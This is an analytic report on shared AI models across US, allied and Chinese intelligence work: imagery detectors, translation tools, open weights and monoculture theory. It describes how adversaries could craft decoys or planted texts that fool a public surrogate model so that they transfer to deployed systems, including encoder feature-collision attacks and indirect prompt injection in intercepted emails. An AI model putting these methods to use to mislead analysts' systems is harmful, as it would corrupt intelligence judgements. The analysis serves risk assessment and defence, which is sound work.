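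NGA manages the whole development pipeline for Maven's computer vision, according to DefenseScoop (2024), but outside companies supply much of the technology. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told an industry conference in May 2026 that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) also reported that a new office would cut purchasing times from years to weeks. That would leave less time to alter a commercial product before it was deployed.

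NGA invited companies to submit vision models for accreditation in a campaign that ran until 21 July 2026. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process and notes that firms with accredited models could have an advantage in bidding for contracts. An earlier pilot had four levels of accreditation, based on how a model would be used and how independently it would operate. NGA wanted the pilot to assess robustness, which can mean anything from coping with haze over an airfield to resisting a decoy built to fool the model, and testing against deliberate deception would be much more useful here than testing against bad weather.

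### Why detectors share less than chatbots

A typical modern detector has two main parts. An encoder turns the image into a long list of numbers that represents its shapes and textures. A smaller part, the head, uses those numbers to draw boxes around objects and label them. The architecture is the design of both parts, and researchers have published many standard architectures that anyone can build. On its web page about its AI programmes, NGA doesn't identify the architectures it uses. Even if Maven used a well-known architecture, an adversary who built the same design and trained it on different images would get different weights, and probably different mistakes.

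A chatbot's vendor does most of the training before the government receives the model, but much of the training that matters for a purpose-built detector comes later. The detector learns from restricted labels to distinguish a missile launcher from a fuel truck, and a foreign service can't rent the trained version. The service may not know which categories the detector uses. It could train a surrogate on its own labelled pictures, but its labellers might separate vehicles that NGA's labellers group together.

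The images can differ as well, because NGA uses government satellites and radar and infrared sensors in addition to ordinary photographs. Paint that makes a canvas launcher look real in a photograph may not give it a realistic radar reflection or heat signature. Testing the decoy on a public model that handles only colour photographs would not reveal this problem.

Commercial imagery removes part of an agency's advantage over its adversaries. NGA's unclassified data lake holds about 1.4 million images, drawn from public elevation data and from companies such as Planet, BlackSky, Capella, ICEYE and Umbra. More than 200 people in government, industry and universities can use it to build and train models. A foreign service might be able to buy pictures from some of the same satellites, directly or through a front company, and see how its own decoys look from orbit. Anyone can also download labelled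 satellite images from open collections such as xView and SpaceNet. If NGA's contractors trained on those too, an adversary could reproduce part of the training, though not the part that used restricted labels.

A shared encoder could restore more of the overlap. Developers often start with an encoder already trained on a very large set of images, because labels are expensive and most images share edges, textures and shapes. They then add a head and train it for their own task. If f is the encoder and h is the government's head, the detector's output for an image x is h(f(x)). The adversary has f, because someone published it, but doesn't have h.

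If the adversary finds an altered view of a launcher, x′, that the encoder maps to nearly the same numbers as y, a picture of an empty field, then f(x′) ≈ f(y). The secret head receives almost the same input for both images, so h(f(x′)) will probably be close to h(f(y)), and the detector will report an empty field. The adversary can do this without knowing the labels. Restricting the labels protects what the head has learned, but it doesn't help the head tell apart two images that the encoder has made nearly identical.

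The government's developers may fine-tune the encoder along with the head, and the adversary would then have only an earlier version of the deployed f. Many detectors also take information from several stages of the encoder, so matching its final output may not be enough. The altered launcher would also have to work in sunlight and shadow, from whatever angle the satellite passed. Experiments would have to measure how often attacks on aerial detectors survive such changes. The public descriptions of Maven don't establish whether it uses a public encoder.

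NGA's interest in synthetic training data could create another link. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a proposal to use pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon systems recognise battlefield conditions. If a public generator produced many of a detector's training examples, an adversary could study how it draws a launcher and which details it gets wrong. NGA has not said which generator, if any, it would use.

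### Google's image models and Vantor's contracts

The clearest public evidence of overlap in imagery analysis concerns Vantor, a satellite company called Maxar Intelligence until 2025. Vantor (2026) announced an agreement in February to put Google's Earth AI imagery models into its Tensorglobe software platform. Vantor can deploy the models on air-gapped government systems and retrain them on a customer's own images. Vantor did not name a government customer in the announcement.

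Vantor's *The Future of Geospatial AI, Now* (2026) gives unusually specific technical detail, reporting that the company had added masked autoencoders, OWL-ViT and SigLIP to Sentry, its monitoring application. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of images. SigLIP learns to match captions with pictures. OWL-ViT takes a typed description, such as "building", and draws boxes around whatever matches it. Google has published versions of SigLIP and OWL-ViT that anyone can download. The Earth AI models learned from satellite and aerial pictures, so their weights probably differ from the public files, but the models may have inherited some of the same weaknesses.

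These models also weaken the argument about restricted labels. A detector that accepts any typed description learns most of its categories during its developer's training, before a government supplies any labels. Vantor's Bill Tinney said that in one demonstration, the system identified ships at an international naval convention and the exact aircraft models aboard them, without any training for the task. He gave no error rate, and vendors pick their best demonstrations. But an agency that used such a model unmodified would be in much the same position as one using an unmodified chatbot.

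Vantor suggests using one of the search tools as a coarse first filter before a better model or a person examines the results. This is a sensible way to cover a large area, but a launcher that the filter missed would never reach a more accurate classified detector at the next stage.

It is less clear whether NGA receives results from these models. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, reported that the company would detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars for the agency and deliver results within hours of taking an image. The order came under Luno A, one of NGA's two programmes for buying commercial analysis. Oxford (2026), in *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space*, reported that the work used Site Sentry, a service Vantor also sells commercially. If Site Sentry is part of the Sentry application, as the name suggests,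 NGA may already be getting counts from models related to Google's public ones. Vantor has not confirmed this, and it may keep a separate version for NGA.

The company also runs GEGD Pro, which gives more than 1.2 million users in over 250 organisations access to commercial and government imagery. Vantor built it on Tensorglobe, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Books $70M NGA Contract for GEGD Pro GEOINT Platform*. The article mentions the Google agreement separately and gives no indication that Earth AI runs in GEGD Pro. If Vantor added the models there, far more people could use them than under a single monitoring contract.

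NGA does not depend on one imagery vendor. It chose 13 companies to compete for work under Luno B, the second programme, which could be worth $200 million, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*. Vantor's Luno B award for change detection is a small part of that, at $5.3 million. The list of winners doesn't show whether the companies' detectors are quite different or whether several of them started with the same free encoder.

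Luno A covers unclassified work, so this evidence is less informative about the detectors on secret networks. But NGA is buying more of its analysis from companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics*. In July 2026 the agency also sought commercial AI to detect changes worldwide for its base maps (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA was starting to train "the best industry models" on its own reports. A language model trained that way would be a copy of a commercial one, tuned on decades of judgements that outsiders cannot see.

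### Translation tools in government use

US intelligence agencies have long used outside translation software. NSA's *Machine Translation Success Story* (2003), from an internal newsletter, describes Arabic translation software that a foreign firm spent seven years developing before the CIA obtained it. Such software usually had to pass a slow and costly code review before use. That kind of review can find a back door in ordinary code, but it would be much less useful for a neural network, whose translation errors come from its weights.

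Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA was using AI for translation before it took up generative models. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, said it was trying all the major generative models without committing to one. He would not name the suppliers of the models the agency used or say whether it used them for anything major on classified networks.

More is public about Lilt, a California company. Its December 2024 press release, *LILT Receives Award to Address Intelligence and Foreign Language Challenges* (Yarborough, 2024), announced a Pentagon contract for hundreds of users in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. They would use the software at several classification levels, including to process intelligence. Lilt claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency from earlier trials but did not explain in the release how the gain was measured.

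DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Lilt a further contract to supply AI translation to forces worldwide. The announcement listed uses from reading foreign technical documents to supporting direct action missions, which are short raids and strikes. The only result it described in detail came from an Army school that teaches in Spanish, which had translated the whole curriculum of an 11-month staff course in a few weeks instead of a year. This shows the software saves labour on cooperative text, where nobody is trying to mislead the translator.

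The Navy has also funded Lilt to work on paper and scanned documents. Lilt's *Adaptive Neural Machine Translation Solution OCR Research and Domain-Adaptation Scaling Prototype* describes software that converts a picture of a page into text before translating it. If the software misreads a smudged "14" in a date as "11", the English translation will have the wrong date, and a linguist who checks only the extracted text won't notice.

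The evidence for other suppliers comes mostly from the suppliers themselves. *Comparing enterprise AI translation software*, published by Systran's French owner, ChapsVision, says Systran has a "long-established presence in the US defense and intelligence community". Systran began in the United States in 1968. RWS's *Secure AI translations for Government* says the company has worked for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community using its product, Language Weaver. Both claims are plausible, since few firms offer engines that can run on a customer's own servers, but neither shows which agencies use the tools today.

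These companies also sell to private customers. Lilt's customers include Intel, Lenovo and Canva, so a foreign service could plausibly use a front company to buy an ordinary account and test sentences on it. It would not get the Pentagon's version, because the 2026 contract pays for military vocabulary and Lilt designed its engine to adapt to particular subjects. An ordinary account might handle the everyday grammar of the rocket-fuel email much as the Pentagon's version would, but translate the name of an unusual valve or missile part quite differently.

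The table gives a judgement for each specialised tool. "Same vendor" means the company sells a public version but has not disclosed how closely the government's copy matches it.

| Tool | Government user | Likely overlap with a public model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGA Maven's detectors | NGA and military commands | Probably low; higher if they use a public encoder | NGA |
| Site Sentry detections | NGA | Same vendor; possibly the same service | Oxford |
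| Earth AI models in Tensorglobe | None identified | Shared components with Google's published models; possibly more | Vantor |
| Lilt | All the main armed services | Same vendor, with added military vocabulary | DefenseScoop |
| Systran | US defence and intelligence, by its owner's account | Same vendor | ChapsVision |
| Language Weaver | Defence, homeland security and intelligence, by its vendor's account | Same vendor | RWS |

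### Whether language models have replaced translation engines

A dedicated translation engine takes in text in one language and produces it in another, and it learns mainly from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. A general language model learns translation along with many other tasks and translates when asked. Agencies that switch to a general model gain convenience, but they also make their translation step more like a public chatbot.

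Language models also change the weaknesses of machine translation. If an intercepted email contains the sentence "Leave the next paragraph out", a dedicated engine will normally just translate it, while a language model might follow it as an instruction, which is known as indirect prompt injection. But a language model can process a whole conversation at once, so it might detect that a translation in which the fuel leaves on the 14th conflicts with three other messages about a delay. An engine that works sentence by sentence can't make that comparison.

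There is no good public measure of how far agencies have switched to language models for translation. Lilt (2022) offered "neural machine translation" that could run in air-gapped environments, and by December 2024 it called its product a "complete Generative AI solution". The change may reflect a new kind of model or only new marketing. SecurityBrief US reported a Lilt survey in which 49% of respondents already used language models such as ChatGPT, or similar tools, for rapid translation. However, Lilt sells translation software, and the respondents were not a sample of intelligence analysts.

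An agency could switch to a general-purpose model for translation without a new translation contract. An analyst with access to GPT-4o on a top-secret cloud can paste in a Russian email and ask for an English translation. Some analysts probably do this already, since it saves opening a second program, but outsiders would not see the change, and the contracts would look the same either way.

Network rules may slow the move away from dedicated translation engines. *Real-time AI Translation Expands Tactical Intelligence for Defense Agency*, from the technology contractor WWT, describes an unnamed agency that could not use cloud translation services because its network was air-gapped, even though those services supported more languages. The agency worked with WWT on a prototype that could run on that network. Such an agency may keep a dedicated engine for years because it already has permission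 to use it.

People still do much of the language work. Bloomberg Government's *Mission Essential Retains $208 Million Linguist Services Order* (2025) reported that the Army could go ahead with a contract for human linguists to support its personnel in Europe. Bloomberg Government's older article *Silicon Valley AI Keen to Solve US-Ukraine Translator Shortages* put federal spending on human language services at nearly 200 times spending on AI language services. That ratio has probably fallen, and it overstates the share of the reading done by people because software costs far less per page.

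Linguists are scarce, so agencies must choose which originals they read. An adversary can exploit this by making material look dull in translation. The intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has a programme called Decipher to find and define coded or unfamiliar terms in large collections of foreign text and speech. According to the programme's description, people can rapidly adapt language "to evade detection". Someone can invent a code word for rocket fuel without using an AI model, but access to a model similar to the agency's would let them check whether the English translation looked too dull for a linguist to read the original.

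## The public record on allied services and China's military

Governments that exchange intelligence can also pass on one another's mistakes. If an American agency and a NATO headquarters ran the same model, their reports could contain the same mistake, just as two American agencies' reports could. The public evidence on America's allies points to shared suppliers more often than to shared models. China's armed forces have experimented mostly with models, some of them American, whose weights anyone can download. Their opponents can therefore study the models' weaknesses unusually closely.

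### NATO

NATO's closest link to US intelligence tools is Palantir's Maven Smart System. In March 2025 the alliance bought its own version for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. According to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement from the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), the system includes large language models and supports "intelligence fusion and targeting". Fusion means combining information from different sources, so NATO bought Maven partly for intelligence analysis.

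Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that US combatant commands around the world already used Maven heavily. NATO took only six months from outlining its requirement to buying the system. This suggests that it changed little of Palantir's existing product, although the NATO agency called its version "customized". By August 2025 NATO had deployed that version across Allied Command Operations, and the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) was training staff to use it in the alliance's largest exercises.

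The American and NATO versions of Maven could still run different language models. NATO's announcement did not name any, and it is unclear whether the alliance's version ever used Claude or changed when the Pentagon began removing Claude. Even if the models differ, Palantir could supply both versions with the same software for splitting up documents and the same standing instructions for summarising them. An outsider would find these harder to study than a model, because nobody can get access to Maven through an ordinary subscription.

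NATO also uses OpenAI's models, but to defend its computer networks. OpenAI announced the arrangement on 17 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. The models review software, investigate suspicious activity and help to test fixes. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. Automated tools can use tokens quickly by repeatedly scanning large bodies of code, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people depend on the models.

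An intruder can also try to mislead a model used for cyber defence by leaving text in malicious code or a network log that the model will read. But NATO gets its access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, which includes a version specialised for advanced security research. The intruder may therefore be able to practise only on a general OpenAI model, which is probably related to the one it wants to fool.

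On the public record, the allies use OpenAI's models more widely than any other vendor's. The EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland have access to its cyber models, and Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. A weakness in these models could affect network defences in several countries at once, though it would not directly change how any of those countries interprets intercepted emails.

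NATO may not keep relying on OpenAI. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) quotes Dylan Browne, the head of NCIA, as planning to use what the agency learns to "evaluate competing solutions". The EU agencies already used models from several vendors when they reviewed 27 software projects.

### Britain, Israel and France

The chief data scientist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, identified publicly only as "Adam C", wrote in 2023 that language models could help with some repetitive intelligence tasks. In April 2024, at about the time Microsoft put GPT-4 into its top-secret cloud, he called them "a really sketchy technology" for analysts, according to a journalist whose account The Stack reported. He was worried about poor reasoning, but he spoke before OpenAI released its first o-series model, so his remarks are weak evidence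 of what GCHQ uses now.

Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with the American company Palantir in September 2025. This gives the British armed forces a supplier in common with the Pentagon and NATO, but it doesn't show which language model, if any, they use, and GCHQ chooses its own technology.

Caution at GCHQ would offer only partial protection. Britain and the United States share a great deal of intelligence, so a British analyst who never uses a language model could still receive an American report based on a mistranslated email. The report would come from a trusted partner, possibly without the original text.

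Israel is a clearer case of commercial models being used close to intelligence work. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military was using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and that it used the cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. Microsoft also supplies OpenAI's models to top-secret American networks, so the two countries share a vendor and probably a model family, but there is no public proof that they ran the same version at the same time. If Israel used Microsoft's ordinary commercial service, its models may have matched the public ones more closely than the American networks' models did, because no air gap would have delayed updates.

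France's armed forces ministry deliberately chose a French supplier, Mistral. An adversary who had prepared a deception on ChatGPT would need it to work on a separately trained model. But Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and if the French armed forces run one of those, an adversary can download the same base model. France's cyber agency, ANSSI, also has access to OpenAI's models.

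### What Chinese military researchers have built

Most of the evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, comes from academic papers, patent applications and procurement notices. These documents can show what researchers tried and what military units wanted to buy, but outsiders have a much harder time learning what PLA analysts use every day.

The best-known example is ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built the tool on Meta's publicly available Llama model. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, identified the base as Llama 13B, which has about 13 billion weights. The researchers adapted it for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available material, and claimed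 that it could support intelligence analysis and command decisions. But they also wrote that current language models invented too much to be used directly in this work. ChatBIT looks like a research prototype, and a small one by later standards.

Haver also found patent applications for tasks that an adversary could more easily exploit. In December 2024, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science applied to patent a way of fine-tuning a general model to turn English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. They discussed several possible base models, including Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. An American agency could write an English-language website containing false claims, run its text through the same base models and see which claims appeared in the Chinese briefs.

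Another application, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, concerned satellite images. When a user asks for information about a target area, software built on Llama models chooses the data and processing needed. Making those choices is a different task from detecting a missile launcher, so an attack on Llama might not change the detections.

The most ambitious design came from a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms company. Its researchers proposed adapting a military model based on ChatGLM, an open model from the developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They would train it on open sources, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, imagery and technical intelligence so that it could support every stage of intelligence work. They chose parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a relatively small number of weights.

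In a common version of this method, the adapted model's weights are W = W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is the original weights and Δ is a compact adjustment learned from the new data. If W₀ is public, an opponent has most of what went into the model but not Δ. An old weakness may not survive even a compact Δ, because a small change to many weights can alter the answer to a particular question. But if the secret data never included the kind of deception an opponent had prepared, Δ might do little to prevent it. The Norinco institute received its patent in May 2025, but a patent isn't proof that it built a working system.

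Chinese military researchers have also trained local models on the outputs of American ones (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). In this process, called distillation, one model learns to imitate another. The local model doesn't receive the American model's weights, but it may learn some of the same mistakes.

### From tenders to working systems

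Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in PLA and defence-industry purchasing records. Only three were likely purchases, or attempted purchases, for intelligence work, and another fifteen were plausible but unconfirmed. One unnamed buyer wanted to collect material from the internet, translate it, and have a large model answer questions and write reports about it. Another wanted a system to detect early signs of infectious disease.

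The third buyer, a research institute of China's state shipbuilding company, asked for tools to prepare documents for an AI model. The institute specified an "OpenAI interface", and Haver concluded that it was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. But many other developers offer interfaces to their models that copy OpenAI's, so the institute could also have meant a Chinese model.

In 2025, the PLA appeared to favour models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. By October, Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to a copy of its report in BusinessWorld. If later purchases followed the same pattern, China's military might depend on one family of models more heavily than the Pentagon now does. Americans trying to deceive the PLA's AI systems could reasonably start by practising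 on DeepSeek's models.

Tenders for tools based on DeepSeek are still a tiny part of Chinese military purchasing. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of these procurement documents over six months, on a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day. They described adoption as "nascent". Some PLA researchers also doubted DeepSeek's reliability, partly because it tended to produce unstable or overly aggressive tactical advice.

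A few requests involve tasks that a deceiver would want to influence. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate several languages, extract key information, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick describe this request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* but caution that such documents don't support comprehensive claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI. The unit might have received a working system, a disappointing trial version or nothing.

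McFaul and Bresnick also found a May 2025 request in which a PLA laboratory sought sixteen advanced Nvidia chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. DeepSeek's best-known 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. If the laboratory meant this model, a tender that appears from the brand name to favour a Chinese model was for one built on American weights.

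The strongest evidence of a working intelligence tool comes from TRS, a Chinese software firm that sells one. Its 2024 annual report suggested that the customers for its open-source intelligence model included "multiple defense departments" and two military universities. TRS derived that model from its general model, which it had built on DeepSeek. Haver takes the firm's claims as evidence that the PLA is probably using DeepSeek for intelligence, but warns that suppliers have reason to exaggerate. Even if TRS did supply the universities, the model could be for teaching or research.

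A US State Department spokesperson made a broader claim in 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). The accusation is from one government against a rival's company, and it doesn't identify a model or a task.

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published more procurement records. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA sought servers in January that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. An October 2024 notice specified Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. Two years of tenders are strong evidence of interest, but there is still little public evidence that intelligence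 analysts regularly use the models.

### Exposure in both directions

Open weights give China's opponents an advantage that China doesn't have against a proprietary American model. A Chinese service that practises attacks on ChatGPT can send questions and read the answers, but it can't inspect the weights, and OpenAI may notice suspicious requests and close the account. An American agency that downloads DeepSeek can run it as often as it likes on its own computers without anyone in China knowing. It can also use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, which makes it much faster to find a change that works.

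Downloaded weights remain usable after a developer releases a newer model. If a PLA unit keeps an old copy of DeepSeek on an isolated network for five years, its opponents can keep the same file for just as long. They would still lack the unit's fine-tuning, instructions and documents, and they can't learn which version to download from a tender that lists only "DeepSeek".

Haver describes a 2023 article in which specialists at China's Academy of Military Science warned that competitors could use generative AI to create fake technical documents and mislead Chinese intelligence. Other analysts, cited by Cheung and Lau, feared that the open-source parts of DeepSeek's ecosystem could invite adversarial manipulation. Supporters of wider use responded by proposing "federated verification", watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. Multifactor authentication controls who can log in, but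 it would not stop an authorised analyst from giving the model a false document.

Haver recommends that Western agencies prepare for Chinese counterintelligence to deceive them in the same way. She cites Chinese researchers' fear of such deception and the PLA's interest in AI for influence operations. These are good reasons to expect an attempt, but she doesn't report a case of Chinese officers testing false material on a public model before planting it.

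The United States and China may even build on the same model. In November 2024, the same month Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta changed its policy to allow US government agencies to use Llama (RSIS, 2025). The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) concerns American companies that put Chinese open-weight models into consumer and business software. If a defence contractor did the same, an American agency could also end up sharing a Chinese base model with the PLA.

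An agency that found a serious weakness in such a model could keep it secret and use it against a foreign military, but that would leave friendly users of the same weights exposed. If the agency told the developer instead, the foreign military could download the corrected version too.

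## Theoretical arguments about monoculture

When several agencies or governments rely on one model, a single weakness in it can harm all of them. Computer security researchers made this argument about operating systems two decades before Microsoft put a language model into a top-secret cloud. Others later extended it to decision-making algorithms. Most of the later theories assume that failures happen by chance, so they apply only in part to attacks by a foreign intelligence service that searches for failures.

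### From identical software to similar algorithms

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. The argument depends on copies of a program being identical. An attacker who finds a flaw in one copy can write a single exploit (code or data that takes advantage of the flaw) and use it on every computer that runs the program. The computers can therefore all fail on the same day, even if each is reasonably well protected.

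eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft later announced "code-scrambling diversity" for its Windows Vista operating system. Techniques of this kind place parts of a program at different locations in memory on different computers, so an exploit that expects something at a fixed location fails. Customers still buy one product, but the attacker no longer faces identical targets.

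This doesn't work for a model's weights. An engineer could shuffle the units inside a neural network, along with their connections, and the file would look different, but the network would still produce the same output for every input. A mistranslation results from what the network computes, regardless of where its weights are stored in memory. An agency that wants its copy to fail on different inputs has to change what it computes, for example through fine-tuning or different instructions.

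Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if nobody attacks it. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a ranking from a single vendor. The human evaluators make independent errors. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they share its errors. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

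The result depends on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list must on average be better than the runner-up on that list. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other does. Yet the hires would be better on average if both firms kept their own evaluators. The loss comes from the second hire. With a shared ranking, the second firm takes the runner-up on a list that may have underrated a better candidate, whom an independent ranking might place higher.

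Something similar could happen if two agencies with few linguists used the same model to decide which documents in a shared pile of intercepts were worth reading. If the model wrongly ranked a document near the bottom, neither agency would read it.

The effect can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the average quality of hires falls by about 4%, though they also construct cases where the harm outweighs the whole benefit of hiring. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another, a firm can do better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in its own model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

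The hiring model also poorly fits agencies that all process the same planted letter. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied a closer case, in which every system fails the same person, such as an applicant whom every employer rejects. The paper extended the idea of monoculture to systems that are not identical but are similar because their developers used the same training data or foundation model. Its "component-sharing hypothesis" is that such systems will fail the same people more often.

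To test it, they divided the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. If two systems each fail 5% of people, both would fail 0.25% of people if their failures were independent. If both in fact fail the same 1.2% of people, the ratio is 4.8.

Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio on three datasets used to study fairness. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. Bommasani and colleagues tested CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a language model, and found that failures overlapped more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they fine-tuned it. This supports the idea that an imagery detector built on an unmodified public encoder is riskier than one whose developers retrained the encoder. But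 both models are small and old by current standards, and the experiments did not include deliberate attacks.

### When an opponent looks for the failures

A model's low error rate on ordinary material provides little protection against an adversary, who can deliberately supply the rare inputs that cause errors. A translation model might mistranslate an unusual sentence structure that occurs in one email in a million, and an agency could use the model for years without harm. An adversary who discovers that structure can put it in every email it plants.

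Checking may also protect less against deliberate attacks when the same model did the work being checked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses software that generative models write, defend and test. When different people do these jobs, a reviewer may catch a flaw that the developer overlooked. If one model does all three, it may miss the same flaw each time, and the attacker faces a uniform, predictable target. An agency would have this problem if one copy of a model translated the rocket-fuel email, a second summarised it and a third checked the summary.

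Models with different weights can still have the same weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposes that this happens because models learn brittle patterns, which help them classify ordinary data but which a slight alteration can disrupt. For example, an aircraft detector might rely on a faint texture that happens to surround parked aircraft in its training images. Because these patterns are in the data, models trained on separate samples of similar data may learn the same ones. An alteration that exploits a shared pattern in one model would then work on the others.

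An adversary can mislead many models with a set of inputs that each fool only some of them. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a group of models by the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of them, divided by the size of the group. A low score means that the models share weaknesses. Suppose the group has 20 models and the target is 85% of them, or 17. If three altered images are enough, the score is 3/20, or 0.15. If each model needs its own attack, the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

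They tried the measure on classifiers of handwritten digits. With small alterations, a group of models with different architectures scored much higher than groups that shared one architecture. They then trained 20 varied classifiers on digits labelled by a single "teacher" model. An attacker needed substantially fewer distinct attacks to compromise 85% of this group. Testing each model separately would have missed this change, because attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before.

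The attacker in these experiments had full access to every model, so the experiments don't measure how well an attack carries over to a model the attacker can't access. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also found lower scores in language models that had learned from a shared teacher, but a failure in those tests meant complying with a harmful request, not misreading a document.

### A worked example

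A simple probability calculation shows how much an adversary gains from practicing on a surrogate. Let S again be the event that the surrogate misreads an item, and D the event that the deployed system misreads it. Suppose each misreads a fraction p of the items the adversary might try. Let r be the correlation between S and D, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same items.

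If the failures were unrelated, both models would fail on a fraction p² of the items. The correlation measures how far the true figure exceeds this, relative to the variance of one model's failures, p(1 − p):

r = (P(S and D) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives P(S and D) = p² + rp(1 − p). The adversary throws away every item that the surrogate read correctly, so the relevant number is the chance of D among the items that remain. Dividing by P(S), which is p, gives

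P(D | S) = p + r(1 − p)

With p = 0.05, an untested item has a 5% chance of misleading the deployed system. If the item has already misled the surrogate, the chance is 24% when r = 0.2 and 62% when r = 0.6. When r = 0, the chance is still 5%, so practising on the surrogate doesn't help. At r = 0.2, the item is 4.8 times as likely to mislead the deployed system as an untested one, the same ratio as in the illustration of Bommasani and colleagues' measure.

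Testing on the surrogate takes little effort, since the adversary needs to try only about 20 candidates on average to find one that the surrogate misreads. The adversary can also make up for a weak correlation by planting several letters. At r = 0.2, if it plants five letters that the surrogate misread, there is about a 75% chance that the deployed system misreads at least one of them, compared with 23% for five untested letters. This calculation assumes that the letters are independent, and each extra letter gives analysts another chance to notice the campaign.

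The formula is exact only when the two failure rates are equal. If the surrogate's rate is p₁ and the deployed system's is p₂, it becomes

P(D | S) = p₂ + r√(p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁) / p₁)

Suppose the surrogate is a weaker model that misreads 20% of items, while the deployed system still misreads 5%. At r = 0.2, a successful test on the surrogate raises the chance that the deployed system will misread the item from 5% to only 14%, because many of the items the surrogate misreads exploit faults that the deployed system doesn't have.

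The value of r is the hardest part to justify because it depends on how the adversary produces its candidates. Two models might make similar mistakes on ordinary news articles, while an input that software has optimised against one exploits a quirk that the other lacks. The reverse is also possible. A correlation measured on ordinary test questions is therefore only a rough guide to r.

An agency might also run each item through several models. A simple mixture model describes the chance that one input misleads all n of them. With probability r, the item touches something that the models have in common, so they all fail or all succeed together, and the chance that they fail is p. With probability 1 − r, they fail independently, and the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. Adding the two cases gives

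P(all n models fail) = rp + (1 − r)pⁿ

For two models, this equals the earlier expression for P(S and D), so r is still the correlation between any pair. Suppose n = 4 and p = 0.3, which might suit material that a skilled forger has already worked on. The chance of misleading all four models is 0.008 if r = 0, 0.154 if r = 0.5 and 0.3 if r = 1. At r = 0.5, using ten models instead of four lowers the chance only from 0.154 to 0.150, because adding models reduces pⁿ but does not change rp.

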